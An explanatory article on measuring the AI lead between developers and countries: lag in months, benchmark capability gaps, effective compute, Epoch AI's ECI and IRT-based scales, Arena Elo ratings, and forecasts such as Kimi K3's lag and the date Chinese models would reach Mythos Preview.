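# How to measure a lead in frontier AI: months behind, capability gaps and effective compute

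## What is a lead in AI, and in what units can it be stated?

A lead in artificial intelligence is the advantage one developer, country or class of AI systems has over another in what its best system can do. Newspapers and governments usually state it in time, for example by saying that Chinese AI is some number of months behind American AI. Others state it as a difference in test scores, or as a ratio between the computing resources used for the two systems. These units do not convert into one another at a fixed rate, so a lead that stays constant in one can grow or shrink in another.

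AI models are the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as a few hundred science questions or a batch of programming jobs, with a rule for scoring them. The frontier is the best capability that any model has reached by a given date. Outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use, so published estimates mostly concern the public frontier, which excludes unreleased models.

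Developers also differ in how they release a model. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a licensed service controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models are closed.

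### Two distances on one graph

A lead can be shown on a graph with calendar time on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The leader's line shows the capability of the best model it has released so far, so the line steps up when the leader releases a better one and otherwise stays flat. The follower's line also rises in steps, but sits lower.

There are two ways to measure how far apart the staircases are. Start at the follower's latest step and go left until you meet the place where the leader climbed to the same height. That horizontal distance is a length of time, the lag. Or stay on one date and go straight up from the follower's line to the leader's. That vertical distance is a number of points on the capability scale, the capability gap. (Many writers call both of them "the gap", so it is worth checking which one a given figure refers to.)

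Suppose the leader scores 100 in January, 110 in April, 120 in July and 130 in October, and the follower reaches 110 in October. The lag is six months, because the leader reached 110 in April. The capability gap in October is 20 points. Both figures describe the same two models on the same day, and neither predicts how long the follower will take to reach 130, which could be three months, six or twelve.

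OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several benchmark scores that no model had reached before. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 passed several of the same scores. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, records a lag of about 4.3 months for each score that both models passed.

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in both months and capability points. It plotted the best open-weight model to date and the best closed model to date as two lines over time, scoring capability on its own index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It then averaged the horizontal distance between the lines over all the capability levels where it could be measured, and the vertical distance over all the dates. The average gaps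 were 3.5 months and 7 points. The uncertainty was large, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points.

All of this assumes that capability can be measured on one axis, and the size of a lead depends heavily on what that axis measures. When the Chinese company MoonshotAI announced its open-weight model Kimi-K3 in July 2026, it ranked ahead of every American rival on WebDev Arena, a contest in making attractive web pages. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model then seven months old. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports both results and notes that a model can catch up in coding while remaining behind in other domains or in aggregate. The first test therefore shows no lag and the second shows one of more than seven months, for the same model at about the same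 time. An index that averages many benchmarks gives a single answer but doesn't remove this unevenness.

### Gap equals speed times lag

A simple formula connects the two distances. Write L(t) for the leader's level at time t, and T for the lag. By the definition of a lag, the follower stands today where the leader stood a time T ago, which is L(t − T). Therefore

gap = L(t) − L(t − T)

In words, the gap is the progress the leader has made during the lag. In the invented example that is the leader's October score minus its April score, 130 − 110 = 20. If the leader improves at a steady speed v, the formula reduces to

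gap = v × T

Ten points a quarter is 3⅓ points a month, and six months of that is 20 points.

The number of points in a month of lag therefore depends on how fast the leader is climbing. If the leader had been climbing twice as fast, a six-month lag would have meant a gap of 40 points, and a 20-point gap would have meant a lag of only three months. Two people can look at the same pair of staircases, disagree about whether the lead is growing, and both be right, because one is thinking of months and the other of points.

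Published figures fit the formula only loosely. For the period from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models four months and 8 points behind closed ones. It described the 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that rate of roughly one point a month, a four-month lag should correspond to a gap of about 4 points.

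Most of the mismatch probably comes from how Epoch decides that a follower has caught up. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. Epoch also measures the lag from the last date when the frontier stood at the follower's level, while the invented example used the first. Using the last date in that example would give a lag of about three months, since the leader stayed at 110 until July. The gap in points is just a difference in scores, so it involves neither choice. A figure in months and a figure in points from the same source may therefore not measure exactly the same distance, and dividing one by the other is a poor way to estimate how fast the frontier is moving.

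A third unit, effective compute, measures what went into a model. It is the amount of computation used to train the model multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation as its rival, and its algorithms get twice as much out of each calculation, it has a sixfold lead in effective compute.

### Which leader, and which follower

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, one country with another, or one company with another. The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of unit.

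Comparisons between countries usually pair the United States and China. Epoch AI takes the best model from each country on each day and finds that the Chinese lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023, with a mean of 7. This comparison overlaps heavily with the one between open-weight and closed models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. A lag for "open models" and a lag for "Chinese models" are therefore not independent evidence, but they can differ. In 2024 Epoch's index rated Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on a par with the best closed model of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An American model had closed the open-weight gap for a while.

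The labels "leader" and "follower" are least secure in comparisons between companies. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* charts OpenAI against Anthropic. For each OpenAI model that set a new company record, it plots how many months earlier or later Anthropic reached the same score. The value is negative where Anthropic got there first. A lag between countries could also change sign, and a single average over several years would hide the change.

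### One lead, several numbers

In late 2026, writers described the American lead over China in percentages, months, benchmark scores and multiples of computing power. On 9 October *China narrowing AI gap with US*, in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the performance gap had narrowed to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, put the American lead at six to nine months and American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. Later that month Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores of 65 for the best public American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many benchmarks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six to seven months behind and the top American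 labs' computing power at about 16 times that of the Chinese labs.

Some of this spread has causes other than the choice of unit. New models came out between October and late November, and Artificial Analysis changed its method. Wang compares the capacity of two countries, while ChinaTalk compares their leading labs. Still, the race could look nearly level to a reader who saw only the 3 percent figure and already over to one who saw only the factor of 16.

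The percentage seems the least meaningful of these figures, because it depends on where the scale's zero is set. In the invented example, the follower's 110 is 15 percent below the leader's 130. Adding 900 points to every score would change nothing about the models, but the follower would then be only 2 percent behind, while the lag would still be six months and the gap 20 points.

The factors of seven and 16 measure physical computing power and make no allowance for algorithms, so they are not leads in effective compute. A large lead in computing power can also evidently coexist with a much smaller lead in capability. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that a 16-fold advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, roughly twice the lag that benchmarks show. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger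 one.

The choice of unit matters because several large decisions rest on the figures. American export policy on chips once aimed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, abandoned that aim in a September 2022 speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. For advanced logic and memory chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible", in the passage reprinted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. In 2026 Anthropic called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and urged democracies not to squander their lead in it. Proposals to slow AI development depend instead on the lead in months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.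 David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", a remark that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* presents as the logic of those who oppose slowing. The fear that one project could come to dominate everyone else concerns the capability gap more than the number of months, because domination depends on how much more the leader can do on a given day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead of that size a decisive strategic advantage. None of these arguments settles how large a lead would be enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's argument and describes putting that question to people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down, none of whom had a clear answer.

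## How is a lag in months calculated?

The six-month lag in the invented example is backward-looking, because it counts back from October to the month when the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to gain 20 points and reach the leader's current level.

Only the backward-looking lag is observable in October, because it depends on data that already exist: the follower's score and a dated list of the leader's past scores. The forward-looking lag depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. The follower needs six months if it gains 10 points a quarter, or a year if it gains 5. Any figure for this lag is a forecast, and scaling01 lists some of the assumptions it requires: the follower's computing power, its talent, and how much new AI speeds up the work. Published lags are therefore usually backward-looking.

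At steady speeds, the backward-looking lag is the gap divided by the leader's speed, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's speed. The two lags are equal only when the speeds are equal. A slower follower will need more time to reach today's frontier than the backward-looking lag.

A forward-looking lag becomes known once the follower matches the leader. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 were a forward-looking lag when OpenAI released o1-preview, and had become a backward-looking lag by the time DeepSeek released R1. A history of matched scores therefore records the forward-looking lags that have ended but omits those still running, which may include the longest. If a follower matches the leader quickly in coding but has not matched it in mathematics, an average over matched scores will include only coding.

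A lag can also be measured as the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of an agreement to pause AI development, calls this the catch-up time and distinguishes it from the backward-looking lag, which he calls the "calendar lag". In his scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Most of the follower's early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and less of that remains to absorb as the gap shrinks. Gan took both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted his model to them, so they are not evidence about any real pair of countries, but they show how far the two measures can differ without contradiction.

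### Where to start the clock

Scores rise in steps as new models are released, so a follower's score rarely matches one the leader had earlier. Suppose the follower had reached 114 in October instead of 110. The leader never scored 114, since it went straight from 110 in April to 120 in July. There are several ways to choose the date from which to count the lag.

- Use the nearest record below the follower. That is 110, from April, and the lag is six months. This overstates the lag, because the follower is already better than the April model.
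- Use the nearest record above the follower. That is 120, from July, and the lag is three months. This understates the lag, because the follower has not yet matched the July model.
- Interpolate. A score of 114 is four tenths of the way from 110 to 120, so start the clock four tenths of the way from April to July. The lag is 4.8 months.
- Fit one smooth line through the leader's records and another through the follower's, and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

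The leader's records just below and just above the follower's score give a bracket for the lag, here three to six months. The bracket's width depends only on the time between those two releases, so it isn't a margin of error. If the leader releases a better model every month, the bracket will be narrow even if the scores are unreliable. Interpolation gives a single number by assuming that the leader had a model that would have scored 114 in the middle of May. That may be roughly true of the company's internal work, but no customer could have used such a model.

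scaling01 prefers fitted lines. They treat leader and follower alike, depend less on the accident of release dates, and show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The drawbacks are that the answer depends on the kind of curve, and that a line hides sudden changes. If a follower really does leap ahead of its own trend with one model, the fitted line will hardly move, and the calculated lag will be too long. For this reason scaling01 reports both the bracket and the distance between the lines.

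The lag also depends on the day it is measured. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a new best model. It then grows by one day every day until the next such release, even if the leader does nothing. An average over all days is therefore longer than an average over release days.

### Epoch AI's four months, step by step

Epoch AI's May 2026 study of open-weight models averaged the lag over all 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose construction is described in the next section. The lag for each day is calculated as follows.

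1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI of any released so far.
2. Go back through the models that set overall records, and find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
3. Count the days since that date.

The lag is the average of the 148 results. In effect, Epoch measures how long the market has had a model that is clearly better than the best open-weight one.

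The word "clearly" needs a definition because every ECI score is an estimate. Epoch uses a method called the bootstrap, which builds a new collection of benchmark scores by drawing results at random from the original one. Each result is put back after it is drawn, so some appear several times in the new collection and others not at all. Epoch then recalculates the index from the new collection, which gives every model a slightly different score. After many repetitions, the spread of a model's scores shows how much its rating depends on which results happened to be in the collection.

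Epoch always compares the open-weight model with an older record holder within the same resampled collection, because one draw may raise both models' scores, and a shared increase is no reason to doubt which model is better. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the draws, it counts as having plausibly caught up, so an older closed model can win 94 draws out of 100 and still count as matched.

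For example, on 28 May, the last day of the study, the best open-weight model in Epoch's table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had set the first record above that score, at 153.5. Going by the scores alone, the lag is a little over six months. But the uncertainty interval around K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, so K2.6 very probably beats Gemini 3 Pro in more than 5% of the draws. In that case the lag is counted from the later release of a closed model that K2.6 almost never beats.

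Over the whole period, the 5% rule produces Epoch's average lag of four months, while a strict comparison of scores produces six. The rule treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the leader is clearly ahead. When an open-weight model has fewer benchmark results, its score varies more between draws, so it is more likely to come out ahead in 5% of them. Poorer data therefore tend to produce a shorter lag, and four months looks more like the low end of what the scores allow than a best guess.

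Calculating the capability gap requires no such rule, because on each day it is one score minus another. Epoch estimates an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. In the published scores, the daily gap ranged from about 6 points at the end of January, just after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, to about 9.5 in March, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro.

Epoch gives two reasons why all these figures may be too small. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot easily train for. *How far behind are open models* puts them 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Second, the leading closed companies do not always release their best models, so the data leave out some of the most capable ones.

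Epoch AI does not always use the same catch-up rule. When it compared American and Chinese models, it skipped the bootstrap and counted two models as equal if their scores were within 1 point of each other. The frontier has recently gained a point in a little under a month, so this allowance shortens the lag by much less than the 5% rule does. The mean Chinese lag of seven months and the open-weight lag of four months both come from the ECI, but subtracting one from the other would be a mistake because they use different catch-up rules and cover different periods. The Chinese average goes back to 2023.

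### Checking the months against the points

A separate estimate of the frontier's speed shows how far apart the May study's four months and 8 points are. From data it accessed on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the frontier had risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that speed a gap of 8 points corresponds to

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

This is nearly three months more than the reported lag. The frontier's speed doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the record in the scores published with the May study also rose at about 14 points a year, from 153.5 in mid-November 2025 to 159.4 in late April 2026.

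The lenient catch-up rule accounts for two of the three missing months. The remaining month or so probably comes from measuring the lag from the date of the nearest record above the follower, which tends to understate it, and perhaps from rounding.

The same data support two answers. On average, a clearly better closed model had existed for about four months. At its usual speed, the frontier would have needed about seven months to cover the distance between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. Converting the interval of 7 to 11 points in the same way gives six to nine months. I would use seven months rather than four to measure how much progress separates the two groups.

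### Kimi K3, from six weeks to eleven months

MoonshotAI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, scaling01 calculated the model's lag behind American models on two indexes. The results range from just over one month to just over six.

| Starting point for the lag | Artificial Analysis index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest American record above K3 | 1.2 months (Claude Fable 5) | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
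| Nearest American record below K3 | 1.6 months (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5.3 months (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Interpolation between the two | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Distance between trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Artificial Analysis index scores of 57 for K3, 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, and Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, came out 49 days before K3, which gives the bracket of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The trend lines for this index are S-shaped curves because its scores cannot go below 0 or above 100.

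The ECI column uses scaling01's own estimate for K3, because Epoch AI had not yet scored the model. The first estimate, 158.3, came from converting K3's Artificial Analysis score with a formula fitted to models that appear in both indexes. Some of Epoch's own test results for K3 came out while the article was in progress, and scaling01 combined them with results published by Moonshot to get a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 just above GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

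The trend lines give a lag outside the bracket, which can happen because individual models lie above or below the lines. In Epoch's September data, GPT-5.3 Codex is nearly one point under the frontier's trend line, so the line reached that model's score more than three weeks before the model came out. A similar offset in July would explain the difference between 5.3 and 6.1 months.

By September, Epoch's official score for K3 was 157.3, almost two points above the preliminary figure. The scores of the neighbouring models had risen too, and K3 was still between the same two. Interpolating with the newer scores gives a lag of 4.9 months. Measuring from the date when the frontier's trend line passed 157.3 gives 5.1 months.

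The uncertainty in the score matters more than the choice among these rules. The 90% interval around K3's September score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The frontier's trend line passed those two scores in early December 2025 and mid-April 2026, so K3 could have been between three and seven months behind on its release day. The bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months leaves out this uncertainty, and it also leaves out how the lag grew after release. On 1 September, K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model in the data, and its lag behind the same two American releases was 5.9 to 6.8 months.

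Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reached a similar figure by judgement. In *On Kimi K3*, he put Kimi K3 at least four months behind the frontier closed models overall, with a median guess of six months.

### The forecast for Mythos Preview

scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag. The target was Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had launched on 7 April 2026. Extended into the future, the Chinese trend line reaches Mythos Preview's level on 7 March 2027, which is 11 months after that launch. The 90% band around the line gives a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months.

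Mythos Preview's score is also scaling01's estimate. Anthropic had published a score only on its own version of the index, and scaling01 converted this to an ECI of 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. The range of 8.7 to 14.4 months assumes a score of exactly 161, so it leaves out this considerable source of error. According to Mowshowitz, K3's preliminary score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line. If so, the line takes nearly eight months to rise the 5.5 points from K3's score to 161, or about 8.5 points a year. At that rate, the line would reach Mythos Preview's true score about six weeks later for each point that score is above 161.

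A pace of 8.5 points a year is also well below the frontier's 14, which is one reason the forward-looking lag is so much longer than the backward-looking one. Another is that the eleven months are counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April. By the same forecast, China needs a little under eight more months from K3's announcement in July.

Trend lines for single companies give earlier dates. Moonshot's line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The line for Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reaches it on 31 December, 8.8 months after the launch. These are the companies whose scores had risen fastest, which could be partly luck, and scaling01 acknowledges that picking them out may introduce some selection bias.

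None of these dates had arrived when Epoch compiled its September data, and no Chinese model in that data had reached 161. A model's score can change between editions of the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI of 159.4 in the May data and 161.7 in the September data. A Chinese model could therefore score 161 on a later edition and still be weaker than Mythos Preview, so it would be safer to check the forecast by comparing the two models on the same edition.

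Some forecasters extend the lag itself instead of the scores. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, plotted the backward-looking lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, where it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reaches zero on 3 December 2026, a date that Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, offers half-jokingly. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but most of the other lags had grown moderately, and the average was almost flat at just under five months. scaling01's projections also depend on the index used, with Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

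## What do gaps in scores and rankings tell us?

Different indexes give different forecasts of when Chinese models will overtake American ones, partly because each index turns test results into points in its own way. Indexes use percentages, ranks, Elo ratings, scales fitted with item response theory (IRT) and time horizons, which can give very different impressions of the same two models.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5

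The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new open-weight model, in April 2026. The table compares V4 Pro's scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
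| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-style science problems | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 100% | 97% | 3 |
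| SMT 2025 | Mathematics contest | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics contest | 96% | 96% | 0 |

(CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from a subset of them.)

V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 on one test and 39 percentage points behind on another. CAISI also calculated a single rating for each model, 1260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro, a gap of 460 points. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier because the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

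DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a shorter estimate, putting the model roughly 3 to 6 months behind. The estimate is based on reasoning benchmarks, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was then about five months old and GPT-5.4 about two, so the estimate is about right for those tests. On agent tasks, where a model works through many steps using tools, DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro only approached the level of Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, in its internal evaluation.

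The lead sounds even smaller in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The report put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and said the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

These figures can all be correctly calculated. They come from different tests and, in Stanford's case, different models, but they differ mostly because they are on different scales.

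### Percentages and ranks

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are for the models taking the test. On PUMaC both models scored 96%, which left hardly any questions on which GPT-5.5 could have pulled ahead. Harder questions can reveal a gap that easier ones hid. In an example from Stanford HAI, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were 1 percentage point apart on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 9 points apart on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A test that is far too hard can also hide a gap, because two models that both score zero may still differ a lot.

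*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off that test designers can't avoid entirely, using a test of 1,000 questions as an example. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test detects small differences between models near that level but very little difference between models far above or below it. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models but has few questions at any one level, so the results are noisier.

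The average gap across several tests also depends on how the tests are weighted. The nine differences in the table have a mean of 14 percentage points. If each of CAISI's five subjects counts equally, so that the three mathematics contests together count as one, the mean is 20.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart its entries are. Stanford HAI listed companies by their best rating in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The top five on its list were Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, in that order. xAI led Google by one point and OpenAI led Alibaba by 32, though each was only one place ahead. A model's rank also depends on how many models other developers release. If a leading company releases three versions of its best model, a follower's model can drop three places without getting any worse or falling further behind in points.

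### Elo ratings and the 2.7 percent

Arena's visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In the chess version, a model A with rating R(A) beats a model B with rating R(B) with probability

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

and the ratings are the numbers that make this formula fit the recorded results best. Only the difference between two ratings matters. Equal ratings mean an even contest, and a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

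The best American model in Stanford's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. Under the formula, a 39-point lead means the American model would get about 56 of every 100 votes, excluding ties. That is a small advantage, and Stanford HAI is right to describe the two as close on this measure.

The 2.7 percent comes from dividing 39 by 1,464. Dividing by the higher rating would have given 2.6 percent. The index seems to have used both methods for another comparison, since it gives closed models' 49-point lead over open-weight ones as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another. With either method, the percentage depends on the rating scale's arbitrary zero. In May 2023 closed models led open-weight ones by 174 points, which Stanford HAI converts to 15.2 percent. By the chess formula, the closed model should have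 won 73 votes in 100, a much bigger advantage than "15 percent better" suggests.

Percentages from different scales can't be compared with each other either. The 3 percent gap that China Daily reported in October is Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The same article cites Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent for March. Combining these figures into one series would wrongly suggest that the gap more than tripled between March and May. The phrase "lowest on record" can only refer to Bloomberg's series, since Stanford's March figure was lower.

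Arena also differs from CAISI's tests because it relies on people voting for the answer they prefer. Stanford HAI warns that length and style can influence these votes whether or not an answer is correct. Both models can presumably handle many of the voters' prompts, which would push the votes towards an even split even if one model were far better at hard tasks. So a model could trail by only a few Elo points on Arena but fail most of the hacking challenges that its rival solves.

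### IRT scales and the 460 points

CAISI labels its ratings Elo too, but it matches models against tasks instead of against each other. It uses the simplest form of IRT, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model i has a capability θ(i), each task j has a difficulty δ(j), and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ(i) − δ(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% probability of solving the task. The probability approaches 100% as capability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. A computer then searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which model solved which task. CAISI's chart of capability over time used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

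On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gap of 460 points is 2.3 such steps, so it multiplies the odds by

3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

Suppose V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time. Its odds of success are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's should be 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%, which is 43 percentage points higher. If V4 Pro solves a task 96% of the time, the same 460-point rating gap implies a success rate of 99.7% for GPT-5.5, which is only 3.7 percentage points higher. The same rating gap can therefore correspond to a large difference in scores on one benchmark and almost none on another.

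The fit is far from perfect, though. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified. If all the benchmark's tasks were equally hard, odds 12.5 times higher would put GPT-5.5 at 97%, but it scored 81%. Part of the shortfall probably arises because benchmarks include tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can, which shrinks the difference in their average scores. The rest is presumably because V4 Pro is closer to GPT-5.5 in some kinds of work than in others, and the figure of 460 falls somewhere between those gaps.

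### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI uses the same curve with one more quantity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

- C(m) is the model's capability. This is the number that Epoch publishes as the ECI.
- D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%.
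- α(b) is the benchmark's slope. A steep slope means that a little extra capability raises the score a lot.
- σ is the logistic curve, as before.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 scores 50% and one with an ECI of 160 scores 73%, a difference of 23 percentage points. Between ECIs of 180 and 190, the same 10-point gap raises the score only from 95% to 98%.

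The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new one only a hard test. If several models in between took both, their results show how much harder the second test is, which places the old and new models on one scale. Ho and colleagues needed this because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index combines 41 benchmarks.

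CAISI fits the results of individual tasks, but Epoch treats the average score on a whole benchmark as a single result because task-level results are often unavailable. As Ho and colleagues point out, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight in Epoch's index without adding any information.

The formula also doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Its predictions stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we multiply them all by ten and divide every slope by ten. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

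### Time horizons

Time horizons measure task difficulty by how long a skilled person needs, rather than on an abstract scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which each model has a 50% chance of success. Because this length is in minutes or hours, it has a natural zero, and one model's horizon can meaningfully be described as twice another's.

Time horizons and the ECI mostly agree on which models are better, but they space them differently. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores, in the paper's own units, with METR's horizons and found the relation

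time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, which means that the scores account for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Adding a fixed amount of capability therefore multiplies the horizon. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling.

If that relation holds, a follower 10 points behind has a quarter of the leader's horizon. The follower could be at one hour when the leader is at four, and later at four hours when the leader is at sixteen. The gap would still be 10 points, but it would have grown from 3 hours to 12.

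### Can any scale measure the size of a step?

The test results alone can't show whether that gap has stayed the same or quadrupled. The Mohs scale, which orders minerals by which can scratch which, has a similar problem. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but when instruments measure hardness directly, the step from corundum to diamond is several times larger than the one from topaz to corundum. Critics argue that AI capability scales likewise put models in roughly the right order, but that the distances between models come from the assumptions of whoever built the scale.

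The argument is easy to accept for raw percentages, because they have a ceiling. It also applies to IRT scales, which estimate distances from data, because those distances depend on the curve assumed to link capability to scores. Suppose four models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on a benchmark. On a logistic curve, they are about equally spaced in capability. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability until they reach 100%, the first step is more than three times as large as the last.

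Many overlapping benchmarks narrow the choice of capability scale, but only if the curves relating capability to score all have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If each benchmark's curve could have a different shape, we could stretch any part of the scale, bend the curves to compensate and predict exactly the same scores. It isn't obvious why the curves for hacking challenges, mathematics contests and recognising places in photographs should have the same shape.

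A related worry is that benchmark developers aim their tests at tasks the newest models can almost do. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress at the frontier nearly doubled around April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived later that year, along with many new tests of reasoning. The change in tests might explain part of the measured acceleration. Even on a perfect scale, higher odds of solving test tasks need not mean a proportional rise in anything else, so tripling the odds of solving CAISI's tasks doesn't necessarily make a model three times as useful.

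The available checks support the objection in part. When Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with the straight-line version, it fitted the scores about equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic), so we can't tell from their data which shape is right. The overall trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, though. They dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the frontier's estimated speed stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 of their units a year, with a median of 0.54. Those runs presumably all used the logistic curve, so they test the choice of benchmarks and not the choice of curve. The close relation with time horizons is weaker support than it looks, because METR fits a logistic curve too and the relation is with the logarithm of the horizon.

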